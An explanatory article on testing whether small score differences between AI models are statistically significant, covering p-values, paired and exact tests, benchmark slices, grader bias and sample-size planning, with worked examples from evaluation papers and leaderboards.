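# Statistical significance of small effects in AI evaluations, across subgroups and benchmark slices

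## What a significance claim says

An AI evaluation gives a model a set of questions, called a benchmark, and reports the share of its answers that are correct or harmful. The differences between models' scores are often small, such as two percentage points in accuracy or half a point in the rate of harmful responses. Statistical significance is a convention for flagging a difference that would be unusual if chance alone separated the scores. The statisticians Ronald Fisher, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed it in the 1920s and 1930s, and evaluators of language models have applied it unevenly. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) described an industry habit of printing the best score in bold, often without testing for significance.

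All the definitions use one invented example, in which models A and B answer the same 2,000 questions. A gets 1,640 right (82%) and B gets 1,600 right (80%). The benchmark has ten slices of 200 questions each. A slice is any part of a benchmark whose questions share some property, such as a subject or a language.

### The terms, on one case

The effect is A's accuracy minus B's. Its observed value is 2 points, because A got 40 more of the 2,000 questions right. Miller follows the usual practice of treating those questions as a random draw from a very large, unseen population of similar questions. The true effect is the accuracy gap over that whole population, and the null hypothesis is that this gap is zero. Another draw of 2,000 questions would have given a somewhat different gap, and the standard error is the typical distance between such an estimate and the true effect.

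To compute it, score each question +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 if both are right or both wrong. Suppose A alone is right on 220 questions and B alone on 180. The average of the 2,000 scores is 40/2,000, or 2 points, and their standard deviation is about 0.447. Then

standard error = standard deviation / √n = 0.447 / √2,000 ≈ 0.010,

which is 1.0 percentage point. That is a realistic figure. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks the standard error of a difference is close to that of a single model's score, which here would be about 0.9 points.

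The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 0.04 to 3.96 points. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) describes it as the range of effect sizes more compatible with the data than those outside it, provided the assumptions hold. The 95% applies to the procedure, not to any single interval, which either contains the true effect or doesn't. If evaluators drew many benchmarks of 2,000 questions and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect.

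The p-value is calculated under the null hypothesis that the true effect is zero. The observed gap is 2.0 standard errors from zero. If the null hypothesis were true, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would occur in about 4.5% of draws, so p ≈ 0.045. The significance level is a cut-off, usually 0.05, that the evaluator fixes before seeing the data. Since 0.045 is below the cut-off, A's lead is statistically significant, though only just.

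A false positive (Type I error) occurs when A and B are equally good over the whole population but p falls below the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.05, this happens in 5% of comparisons between equal models. A false negative (Type II error) occurs when A is better but p is above the cut-off. Power is the probability of a significant result when the true effect has a given size. Here the observed lead must exceed 1.96 points to be significant, so if A's true lead is exactly 2 points, power is roughly 52%. An evaluator who repeated the comparison with 2,000 new questions would therefore have little better than an even chance of another significant result, even though the effect is real.

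### What the p-value leaves open

The calculation of a p-value assumes that there is no effect, so its result can't also be the probability of that assumption. A p-value of 0.045 therefore doesn't mean that there is a 4.5% chance that A's lead is a fluke and a 95.5% chance that it is real. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), which gives the American Statistical Association's position, rejects that reading.

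The two numbers can be far apart. Suppose a developer tests 100 small changes to a model, each on 2,000 questions as above. Ten of the changes truly add 2 points and ninety do nothing. At 52% power, about five of the ten real improvements reach significance, and so do four or five (5%) of the ninety useless changes. Nearly half of the significant results are then false, although every one has p below 0.05. If ninety of the changes were real improvements and ten were useless, about 1% of the significant results would be false. A reader can't tell from the p-value which case applies.

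Statistical significance also doesn't measure the size of a gap. If two models disagree on a fifth of the questions, a gap of 6.3 points on 200 questions, 2 points on 2,000 or 0.2 points on 200,000 gives p ≈ 0.045. A customer would care much more about the largest of these gaps than the smallest.

A large p-value isn't evidence that two models are equal. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that check whether citations are genuine, reports a gap of 0.3 points between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 in F1, a score that accounts for both missed fabrications and false alarms. The p-value was 0.74, but the 95% interval ran from a 1.5-point lead for one model to a 2.2-point lead for the other, so the models may be level or either may be slightly ahead.

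Greenland and colleagues point out that a p-value depends on every assumption behind its calculation, including the assumption that nobody picked the comparison because of its result. An evaluator who looks through ten slices and reports the most striking one violates that assumption, so the reported p-value no longer fits the definition.

These misreadings are common among people with training. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, from students to statisticians and teachers of methodology, and found widespread errors in every group. Confidence intervals helped with some of these errors, but error rates stayed high. They attribute part of the problem to the usual procedure, which combines two different ideas. Fisher used the p-value to weigh the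 evidence in one experiment, while Neyman and Pearson wanted a decision rule with a known error rate over many experiments. A 5% cut-off controls that error rate but gives little information about any single result.

### Which questions the claim covers

The discussion so far has relied on a population of similar questions, but an evaluator may not want to generalise to one. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on all the potential questions similar to those. A single accuracy figure tends to conflate the two. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued the report in February 2026 as AI 800-3.

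Two models can differ significantly on a benchmark's own questions but not on the wider population of questions. Suppose A and B each always give the same answer to a given question, and A gets 30 more of the 2,000 questions right, a lead of 1.5 points. Every rerun will give the same lead, so it has no error as a measure of performance on these questions. It still has a standard error of 1.0 point as an estimate for the wider population, because another 2,000 questions might have suited B better, and p is about 0.13. Wang makes the same argument with 100 true-or-false questions, of which one model gets 50 right and the other 52. The number right would typically shift by about 5 from one draw of questions to the next, so a gap of 2 doesn't show which model would do better on new questions, however consistent the models are.

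Real models do vary their answers from run to run, which gives benchmark accuracy an error of its own. For one model's score, with n questions and R runs of each, the two variances are

- on these questions: (answer variance) / (n × R)
- on the wider population: (question variance + answer variance / R) / n

Answer variance is how much a model's results on the same question vary between runs, averaged over questions. Question variance is how much its expected result varies from question to question. More runs per question push the first expression towards zero, but they don't reduce the question variance term in the second, which shrinks only with more questions.

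Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both parts for 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, running each problem five times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 53.3% and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 48.7%. On the fixed set of problems, the 95% intervals are about ±1.8 and ±2.3 points. The published variances imply a standard error of 1.5 points for the 4.6-point gap, which gives a p-value near 0.002, though Zhou and colleagues don't run this test themselves. Sonnet was better on those 99 problems, but for new problems each interval widens to about ±9 points. When Zhou and colleagues compared the models directly, by redrawing the set of problems at random 2,000 times and recomputing the gap each time, the pair was unresolved at the 95% level. The same was true of 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours on their leaderboard.

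They also tried treating all 495 runs of a model as independent questions. The resulting interval was typically half as wide as it should be for claims about new problems and twice as wide as it should be for claims about the fixed set. The standard error in the running case comes from the spread across questions and applies to generalised accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, the web announcement of AI 800-3, says that the usual standard error for the plain average of a model's question scores is valid for generalised accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy.

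How much the two verdicts differ depends on the setting. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the average model either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, which left little answer variance. When Wang compared pairs of models, however, the noise from answers was typically larger than the noise from questions. These findings are compatible because subtracting one model's score from another's cancels the difficulty that both models share, which removes much of the question variance. Temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, also matters. Zhou and colleagues set it at 0.3, while Wang's pattern is clearest between 0.7 and 1. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that question noise was larger at a temperature of 0.2 and answer noise was larger at 0.8.

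Most evaluators want the wider claim, which covers similar questions beyond those in the benchmark. Wang allows exceptions, such as a driving test whose questions are public, or a set of famous open problems where the aim is to solve those particular ones. NIST lets evaluators choose but wants them to state their choice. The wider claim assumes an ideal case in which benchmark questions are drawn at random from a defined population, and hardly anyone draws them that way. Zhou and colleagues, for example, took the most recent problems on one website and describe these as a census of one window of time. "Similar questions" then means something like "questions that the same process might have produced", and a claim about mathematics or coding in general needs further justification.

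*When Should LLMs Reason?* (2026) reports one comparison across 15 benchmarks involving chain-of-thought prompting (having the model write out its reasoning). The p-value is 0.001 when the questions are pooled and 0.13 when each benchmark counts as one observation. Part of the change comes from weighting, since the second test weights small and large benchmarks equally.

### Why slices are hard

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so a slice with a tenth of the questions has a standard error about 3.2 times (√10) as large. The table applies this to the running case, under the assumption that the models disagree as often within the slice as overall.

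| | Whole benchmark | One slice |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 2,000 | 200 |
| Standard error of the gap | 1.0 point | 3.2 points |
| 95% interval around an observed gap of 2 points | 0.04 to 3.96 | −4.2 to 8.2 |
| p-value for that gap | 0.045 | 0.53 |
| Power if the true effect is 2 points | 52% | 10% |

Suppose A is truly 2 points better than B in every one of the ten slices. The observed gaps will still vary widely around 2 points. Typically, A leads by about 7 points in its best slice and trails by about 3 in its worst, and B comes out ahead in two or three slices. About one slice in ten reaches significance, and which one does is a matter of chance. Someone reading the breakdown would mistake this noise for strengths in some subjects and weaknesses in others.

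Slices in published benchmarks often have fewer than 200 items. *HALLMARK* sorts fabricated citations by type, and some types have 30 items. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest gap between two tools that a test would detect with the stated power (usually 80%). In the worst case, it is about 36 points for a type with 30 items and about 22 points for one with 76.

The overall p-value doesn't settle three questions about results broken down by slice: whether there is an effect on average, on how many slices it holds, and on which ones. A's average lead is 2 points if it leads by 2 on every slice, but also if it leads by 6 on five slices and trails by 2 on the other five. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, treat the last two questions as separate problems, counting and identification, for algorithms compared over several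 datasets. They also warn against relying on a familiar test of the hypothesis that there is no effect on any dataset, because rejecting it establishes only that there is an effect on at least one. It takes less evidence to show that several effects exist than to show where they are, so an evaluator might be able to defend the claim that there is an effect on at least four of the ten slices but be able to name only two.

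## Testing a small difference on one dataset

Claims about ten slices or fifteen benchmarks combine many tests of single differences, so this section explains the single test. The earlier example compared A and B question by question rather than by their averages. Miller recommends this paired test whenever two models answer the same questions. Whether a 2-point gap counts as significant can depend on which test is used.

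Suppose A and B answer 2,000 questions, as before, and A again leads by 2 points. This time A scores 80% and B scores 78%, and they disagree less often:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 1,430 | 170 |
| **A wrong** | 130 | 270 |

### The paired test

1. On each question, subtract B's score from A's. The result is +1 on 170 questions, −1 on 130 and 0 on the other 1,700.
2. Average the differences: (170 − 130) / 2,000 = 0.02, or 2 points.
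3. Find their standard deviation. The average squared difference is 300/2,000 = 0.15. Subtracting the square of the mean (0.0004) leaves a variance of 0.1496, so the standard deviation is 0.387.
4. Divide by the square root of the number of questions: 0.387/√2,000 = 0.00865. The standard error is 0.865 points.
5. Divide the gap by its standard error: z = 2/0.865 = 2.31. On a normal curve this gives p ≈ 0.021.
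6. Go 1.96 standard errors either side of the gap. The 95% interval runs from 0.3 to 3.7 points.

The same steps work for partial marks or for a model's average score over several attempts at each question. If the questions are clustered, the standard error in step 4 usually needs to be larger.

### McNemar's test

For right-or-wrong scores there is an older and shorter calculation, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It uses only the discordant pairs, the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If A and B are equally good, each discordant pair is as likely to favour A as B, like the toss of a fair coin. In 300 tosses, heads should come up about 150 times, with a standard deviation of √300/2, or 8.7. A won 170 times, which is 20 more than expected. Writing b for the questions that only A got right and c for those that only B got right,

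z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = 40 / √300 = 2.31,

and p is again 0.021. The two calculations differ only in the third decimal of z, because McNemar's version works out the spread on the assumption that the models are equal.

The 1,700 questions on which the models agree do not affect this p-value. If the benchmark had 20,000 questions and the same 300 disagreements, p would still be 0.021, although the gap would be only 0.2 points. At a fixed gap, more disagreement adds noise and raises p. In the earlier example, A and B disagreed on 400 questions, 220 to 180, and the same 2-point lead gave p ≈ 0.045.

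### What pairing gains

An unpaired test uses only the two averages. The standard error is 0.89 points for A's score and 0.93 for B's, so the standard error of the gap is √(0.89² + 0.93²) = 1.29 points. That gives z = 1.55 and p ≈ 0.12. This test allows for the chance that A got easier questions than B, which can't have happened here because both models got the same questions.

How much pairing helps depends on the correlation between the models' scores, which is high when they find the same questions hard. Miller gives the relation, in which ρ is the correlation:

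(paired standard error)² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × ρ × SE_A × SE_B

In the example ρ is 0.55. The table keeps the scores at 80% and 78% and varies only the correlation.

| Correlation | Questions on which the models disagree | Standard error of the gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 664 | 1.29 points | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 465 | 1.08 points | 0.063 |
| 0.55 | 300 | 0.86 points | 0.021 |
| 0.7 | 200 | 0.71 points | 0.005 |

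Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a post about Miller's paper, put the correlation between frontier models at 0.3 to 0.7 on popular evaluations. The same 2-point lead is therefore significant at a correlation of 0.7 but not at 0.3. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found correlations from 0.45 to 0.99 between neighbours in the top ten of a leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

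For two models with similar scores, pairing reduces the variance of the estimated difference by a fraction roughly equal to the correlation between their scores, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third at 0.5, but the paper's formula gives one half. Kotawala checked the gain on 40 comparisons among five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In every comparison, the unpaired test needed more questions than the paired test to detect the observed gap, with a median ratio of 2.15.

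Pairing doesn't remove the randomness in each model's answers, which more runs per question reduce.

The paired test also needs the results for each question, and developers often publish only totals. An outsider then has to use the unpaired test, which overstates the standard error of the difference when the scores correlate positively. In that case, the outsider may miss a real gap, but any gap that is significant in the unpaired test would also be significant in the paired test. Miller asks developers to publish the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation next to the scores.

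### Small counts and exact tests

Both calculations use a normal curve to turn z into a p-value. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this step when the average includes many independent observations. The approximation works well with 300 discordant pairs but not with a handful, and even a long test yields only a handful when the outcome is rare.

For example, A and B are each given the same 1,000 prompts that try to draw out harmful responses. B responds harmfully to 10 (1.0%) and A to 4 (0.4%), and both respond harmfully to three of the same prompts. That leaves 7 prompts on which only B fails and 1 on which only A fails. McNemar's test uses only these eight prompts, and gives z = (7 − 1)/√(7 + 1) = 2.12 and p ≈ 0.034.

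An exact test counts the possible outcomes instead of approximating them with a curve. Eight fair coin tosses have 256 equally likely sequences, and 18 of them split 7–1 or 8–0 in either direction. This gives p = 18/256 = 0.070, so the result is no longer significant. The mid-p test is a compromise that counts only half the probability of the observed split, which gives p = 0.039.

| Discordant pairs | Normal approximation | Mid-p | Exact |
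|---|---|---|---|
| 170 to 130 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.024 |
| 7 to 1 | 0.034 | 0.039 | 0.070 |
| 5 to 0 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 0.063 |

The last row means that no comparison with five or fewer discordant pairs can be significant at the 0.05 level on the exact test, however many questions the benchmark has.

The exact test keeps the false positive rate at or below 5%, but it misses more real effects than the other two tests. With eight discordant pairs, its result is significant only for an 8–0 split, which equally good models produce 0.8% of the time. The other two tests also count a 7–1 split as significant, which raises their false positive rate to 7%. No simple cut-off gives exactly the intended 5% with only eight discordant pairs.

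The choice of test matters less on larger samples. Kotawala simulated comparisons on 500 questions and found that all the usual tests had false positive rates within 1.1 percentage points of 5%. When effects were sized to give 80% power, median power was 79% for McNemar's test and the mid-p test, and 76% for the exact test. The tests then disagree about significance mainly when p-values are close to the threshold, as they do for one pair of models on the HellaSwag benchmark.

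### How far to trust intervals on small benchmarks

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, used simulations to test intervals on small benchmarks. Simulation let them set the true accuracy, which is unknown in real data, and count how often each kind of interval contained it. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 100%. For each one they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), making 80,000 datasets in all. They did this for one model on independent questions, one model on clustered questions, two models on separate questions and two models on the same questions. They also tested intervals for F1 scores, which aren't simple averages.

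For one model on 100 independent questions, the standard 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and less often on smaller datasets. The other designs showed similar failures. In the clustered design, the intervals were too narrow when data were scarce, even with the usual correction for clusters.

The failure is clearest when scores are extreme. If a model gets 20 out of 20 right, its scores don't vary, so the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval containing only 100%. Bowyer and colleagues found intervals like this in published results on a 20-question test of tool use, along with others that extended past 100%.

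For a single model's score they recommend either of two replacements:

- The Wilson interval collects every true accuracy that the observed score doesn't contradict, and uses the standard error that each candidate accuracy implies. For 20 out of 20 it runs from 84% to 100%.
- A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, here one that treats all accuracies as equally likely, and updates it with the results. For 20 out of 20 it runs from 84% to 99.9%.

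They prefer Bayesian intervals for comparing two models. If the models answer different questions, the evaluator draws many plausible accuracies for each model and takes the middle 95% of the differences. If the models answer the same questions, the calculation also estimates the correlation between their results. Unlike a p-value, both methods give the probability that model A is better than model B, given the prior.

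The main simulations gave the Bayesian intervals some advantage by drawing the true accuracies from the same prior that the Bayesian method assumed. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the simulations with other distributions. In these, the Bayesian intervals for single models were too wide at small sample sizes, but across the designs their coverage was generally no worse than that of the standard intervals.

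In one of these checks, which is directly relevant to small effects, Bowyer and colleagues gave both models the same true accuracy. The standard paired interval and the Bayesian one had very similar coverage. When the true accuracies are equal, an interval misses the truth exactly when the matching test reports a false positive, so the standard paired calculation did about as well as the Bayesian one as a test for any difference at all. The Bayesian interval was more reliable when the true accuracies differed, so it is better for estimating the size of a gap.

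Bowyer and colleagues warn that the approximation is unreliable with "fewer than a few hundred" questions, though they don't give an exact cut-off. Many benchmark slices are much smaller than that. When they wrote, LiveBench, a regularly updated benchmark, averaged 55 questions per task, and FrontierMath had about 300 problems in 23 categories, some of which had fewer than three problems. They argue that each sub-task needs its own analysis, because the approximation can be unreliable on a small sub-task even when the whole benchmark is large.

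Small-sample methods don't always suit large benchmarks. Arawjo (2026) reports in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that a Bayesian method for paired right-or-wrong scores gets worse beyond about 125 questions.

### The paired bootstrap

The bootstrap replaces the standard-error formula with repeated resampling. The evaluator draws 2,000 questions from the original 2,000 with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn question keeps both models' scores, which preserves the pairing. The evaluator computes the gap, repeats the process perhaps 10,000 times, and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the gaps. If that range excludes zero, the difference is significant. In the running example, the range is close to the 0.3 to 3.7 points from the formula.

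Miller considers this unnecessary for an average over many questions, since the formula gives the same answer with less work. Kotawala recommends it for graded scores, and in the 500-question simulations it performed as well as McNemar's test. It's also convenient for measures such as F1 that have no simple formula.

Bootstrapping doesn't make up for a small sample, because resampling can only reuse outcomes that have already occurred. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, bootstrap intervals were too narrow, much like the standard ones, and Arawjo warns against using them below 100 items. Suppose 1,000 prompts produce four discordant pairs, all in A's favour. Every resample then shows either a lead for A or a tie, and only about 1.8% are ties. The 95% interval therefore excludes zero, which makes the difference look significant. But the exact p-value is 0.125, because four fair coin tosses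 all land the same way one time in eight.

### Two checkpoints on a cyber range

Evaluations of dangerous capabilities often rest on very few runs, because each run is long and expensive. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. One range, "The Last Ones", requires a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's model finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model finished it in 6 of 10.

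The success rate doubled, from 30% to 60%. Run 4 of one checkpoint has no special connection with run 4 of the other, so the runs aren't paired, and the appropriate test is Fisher's exact test rather than McNemar's. It is calculated with the total fixed at nine successes in 20 runs, assuming that the checkpoints are equally capable. Any nine of the 20 runs are then equally likely to be the successful ones, and the newer checkpoint would have six or more of them 18.5% of the time. A split at least this lopsided in the other direction is just as likely, so p ≈ 0.37.

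The older checkpoint finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts, so the newer one would have needed 9 of 10 to reach significance, since 8 of 10 gives p ≈ 0.07. The newer checkpoint's lead over OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has the same p-value of 0.37, because GPT-5.5 also finished in 3 of 10 attempts.

Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that Fisher's test is conservative with so few runs. The usual normal approximation gives p ≈ 0.16, which also isn't significant. Applied to these counts, their Bayesian method gives a probability of about 90% that the newer checkpoint has the higher success rate, with a 95% interval for the difference from roughly −13 to +60 points. The newer checkpoint is probably better on this range, but ten runs each provide very little information about how much better.

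AISI describes the newer checkpoint's results as stronger and doesn't claim that 6 out of 10 differs significantly from 3 out of 10. It also had evidence from a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before and which the newer checkpoint finished in 3 of 10 attempts. One success is enough to show that a model can finish a range, but claiming that one checkpoint finishes more often than another requires a significance test.

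Comparing step counts might have been more sensitive than comparing completions. AISI also counts completed steps, and the older checkpoint averaged 22 of 32. A test on step counts would distinguish a run that failed at step 31 from one that failed at step 5, while both count simply as failures in a test on completions.

### When the grader favours one model

All these tests assume that the scores are right, or at least that the grader errs equally often on both models. This assumption can fail if a script extracts the final answer from a format that one model uses more consistently, or if a language model acting as judge gives higher scores to longer or more confident answers.

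Suppose A and B are both truly right 80% of the time. The grader wrongly rejects 2% of right answers from either model. It wrongly accepts 12% of A's wrong answers, because A explains its mistakes persuasively, but only 2% of B's. The measured scores are

- for A: 80% × 0.98 + 20% × 0.12 = 80.8%
- for B: 80% × 0.98 + 20% × 0.02 = 78.8%

The 2-point gap comes entirely from the grader. If the models disagree on 15% of the graded questions, as in the running case, more questions make matters worse:

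| Questions | Standard error | 95% interval around a measured gap of 2 points | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.73 points | −1.4 to 5.4 | 21% |
| 2,000 | 0.86 points | 0.3 to 3.7 | 64% |
| 10,000 | 0.39 points | 1.2 to 2.8 | over 99% |

A larger sample reduces the standard error but not the grader's bias, so an effect that comes only from that bias becomes more likely to test as significant as the sample grows. Bias can also hide a real effect if the grader favours the weaker model.

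Researchers often check a judge by measuring how well it agrees with human graders on a sample, but that wouldn't reveal this problem. Here the judge grades 97% of all answers correctly. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, would be about 0.91, or "almost perfect" on the customary scale. Both figures average over the two models, so they hide the difference between them.

Arawjo found the same problem in simulations of tests on raw judge scores. For many measures of agreement, the risk of a false positive was highest when the judge agreed almost perfectly with humans. This is plausibly because a more consistent judge adds less random noise, which makes a small remaining bias easier to detect. One demonstration used a real judge with "substantial" agreement with humans. In it, hypothetical researchers combined several judges, held back data for validation and had two people score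 a random subset, but still got a highly significant false result.

Arawjo's remedy is prediction-powered inference, a method that uses a small set of human grades to estimate the judge's bias and subtract it. In its simplest form,

corrected gap = judge's gap on all questions + average of (human gap − judge's gap) on the questions that humans also graded.

Suppose people grade both models' answers to 300 further questions, drawn at random from the same source, and find that the judge overstates A's lead by 2 points. The corrected gap is then zero. The correction has a standard error of about 1.4 points, which raises the total standard error from 0.86 to 1.65 points. The 95% interval for the corrected gap is about ±3.2 points, too wide to confirm or rule out a 2-point effect. Reducing the correction's standard error to half a point would take human grades on about 2,400 questions.

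Arawjo's software does not report a corrected result with fewer than 15 human labels. Arawjo also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the squared correlation between a judge's scores and human scores should be at least 0.4, and that a judge below 0.2 is too poor to use.

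## How many questions a small effect needs

If A truly leads B by 2 points and the two disagree on 15% of the questions, a paired test on 2,000 questions detects the lead about 64% of the time. An evaluator who wants better odds has to work out how many questions are needed before running the test. The usual target is 80% power at a significance level of 0.05.

### The formula for paired data

A gap is significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Observed gaps scatter around the true effect, and 80% of them exceed a point 0.84 standard errors below it. Power therefore reaches 80% when the true effect is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. The standard error is σ/√N, where σ² is the variance of the question-by-question differences and N is the number of questions. Setting the effect equal to 2.80 × σ/√N and rearranging gives

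N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / effect²

minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ / √N

For right-or-wrong scores, σ² is the discordant share minus the square of the effect. In the running example, σ² is 0.1496, so detecting a 2-point effect takes 7.85 × 0.1496 / 0.0004, or about 2,900 questions. Halving the effect quadruples the number of questions needed, because the formula divides by the square of the effect. A 1-point effect takes about 11,800 questions, and a half-point effect takes about 47,000.

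When the effect is small, its square is negligible, so σ² is close to the discordant share. With a discordant share of 0.15, a slice of 200 questions has a minimum detectable effect of 2.80 × √(0.15/200), or 7.7 points. The table shows the minimum detectable effect for other slice sizes and discordant shares.

| Questions | 5% discordant | 15% discordant | 30% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.4 points | 7.7 points | 10.9 points |
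| 500 | 2.8 | 4.9 | 6.9 |
| 2,000 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

The top-left figure is rough, since 5% of 200 questions is only ten discordant pairs, too few for the normal curve to be reliable.

Two comparisons on the same benchmark can therefore have different minimum detectable effects. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) tested several ways of helping models answer questions about long videos. Injecting extra evidence changed the result on 2.5% to 7.5% of questions, fewer than changing which video frames the model saw did. So a 3.0-point gain from injection was more informative than a 3.5-point gain from frame selection on the same number of questions.

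The paper also says that effects below the minimum are "more often missed than found", but this is true only of effects smaller than 70% of the minimum (1.96/2.80), which have less than a 50% chance of detection.

### Choosing the inputs

The evaluator has to choose an effect size and estimate a variance. The effect should be the smallest gap that would change a decision, such as which model to deploy. The variance can come from a pilot, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises adding a margin because a pilot estimates it imprecisely. Suppose a pilot of 100 questions finds 15 discordant pairs. The 95% Wilson interval for the discordant share is 9% to 23%, so detecting a 2-point effect could take anywhere from 1,800 to 4,600 questions.

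An evaluator can infer little about this variance from a benchmark's difficulty. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) calculated how many questions it takes to show that a compressed model matches the original to within 2 points. MMLU needs 2,164 questions, while GPQA, a harder benchmark, needs only 749 because compression changes fewer of its results. These counts are for establishing equivalence, which requires a different formula from detecting a gap.

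Running each question several times also lowers the minimum detectable effect, but the variance between questions limits how far it can fall. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recounts an example from Miller in which extra runs lowered the minimum from 13.2 to 7.5 points without adding questions.

Reruns don't count towards N, however. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) describes a study of coding models whose pilot suggested 55 pairs of runs per model. The full study ran 13 replicates of each task, far more than 55 pairs in total, but there were only 36 tasks. The paper concedes that its power depends on those 36 tasks, "which no calculation sized". (The next section deals with such clusters.)

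### A leaderboard reanalysis

In May 2026, Kotawala applied these formulas to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The data were right-or-wrong scores on every question for two versions of Llama-3-8B, two of Gemma-7B and one of Mistral-7B. The scores came from four tests: ARC-Challenge (science questions), HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues), Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and GSM8K (school mathematics). With ten pairs of models and four tests, there were 40 comparisons.

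For each pair, Kotawala calculated N\*, the number of questions that would give 80% power if the true effect equalled the observed gap. The resolution ratio is the number of questions in the test divided by that requirement:

q = N / N\*

A pair with q of at least 1 is "resolved". One with q = 0.5 would need a test twice as long.

| Observed gap | Pairs | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 point | 3 | 3 |
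| 1 to 2 points | 4 | 4 |
| 2 to 5 points | 10 | 4 |
| 5 to 15 points | 17 | 0 |
| Over 15 points | 6 | 0 |
| All | 40 | 11 |

Every gap of 2 points or less was unresolved, and every gap above 5 points was resolved. In the most extreme case, Mistral and Llama-3-8B differed by one question out of 1,267 on Winogrande, and N\* came to about 2.4 million. Kotawala advises against treating that as a target sample size, because the observed gap is practically zero.

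A difference between two models can be statistically significant but still unresolved. Since q equals (z/2.80)², resolving a pair of models takes a z of at least 2.80, or a p-value of about 0.005 or less. On HellaSwag, Gemma-7B beat Llama-3-8B by 0.46 points over 10,042 questions. Gemma alone was right on 295 questions, and Llama alone on 249. McNemar's test gives p = 0.049, which is just significant, but q is only about 0.5. If the true effect were 0.46 points, a repeat of the same size would have about an even chance of finding a significant difference.

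The boundaries at 2 and 5 points depend on these particular tests and models. Kotawala also examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, and found four of the nine pairs of adjacent models unresolved. The 0.91-point gap between the seventh and eighth models, which disagreed on 594 questions, was comfortably resolved, but the 0.86-point gap between the eighth and ninth, which disagreed on 1,471, was not. Correcting for the number of pairs tested would raise the number of questions needed in every case.

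When Kotawala tested the formula on three pairs with gaps of 6 to 10 points, random samples of N\* questions from the real results gave a significant difference in 80% to 83% of 1,000 trials. With a fifth fewer questions, the figure fell to around 70%. This confirms the arithmetic for gaps of a known size, but the observed gap on a real leaderboard is an estimate. When Kotawala resampled the questions for the seven closest pairs, only four stayed clearly unresolved. For the other three, the plausible range of N\* extended below the number of questions in the test.

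### A factor-of-two error

Most sample-size calculators are for unpaired tests. A tempting shortcut is to take the calculator's answer and multiply it by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two models' scores. This works only if the original answer allowed for the variance of both models. For two models with accuracy near p, the variance of the difference is about

2 × p(1 − p) × (1 − ρ)

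A formula that uses only one model's variance, p(1 − p), omits the factor of 2, so the shortcut gives half the number of questions needed. In the running example, where ρ is 0.55, it gives about 1,470 questions instead of 2,900. With 1,470 questions, the evaluation has 51% power instead of 80%.

Kotawala's example has accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3. The correct requirement is 1,028 questions, but the shortcut gives 515. Across the 40 leaderboard pairs, the median ratio of the shortcut's answer to the correct one was 0.50. Kotawala claims that common tools make this mistake easy, and names three: a formula in Jacob Cohen's 1988 textbook on power, the program G\*Power, and the pwr package for the programming language R. Kotawala doesn't claim that published evaluations have made the mistake.

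The charge against pwr appears to be wrong. Champely's manual page, *Power calculation for two proportions (same sample sizes)*, defines n as the number of observations in each sample. A worked example in UVA StatLab's *Proportion tests* uses the function to compare rates of 5% and 10% with 90% power, and the result is 567 per group. A formula that includes both variances also gives 567, while one with a single variance would give 284. Multiplying pwr's answer by 1 − ρ is therefore a reasonable approximation.

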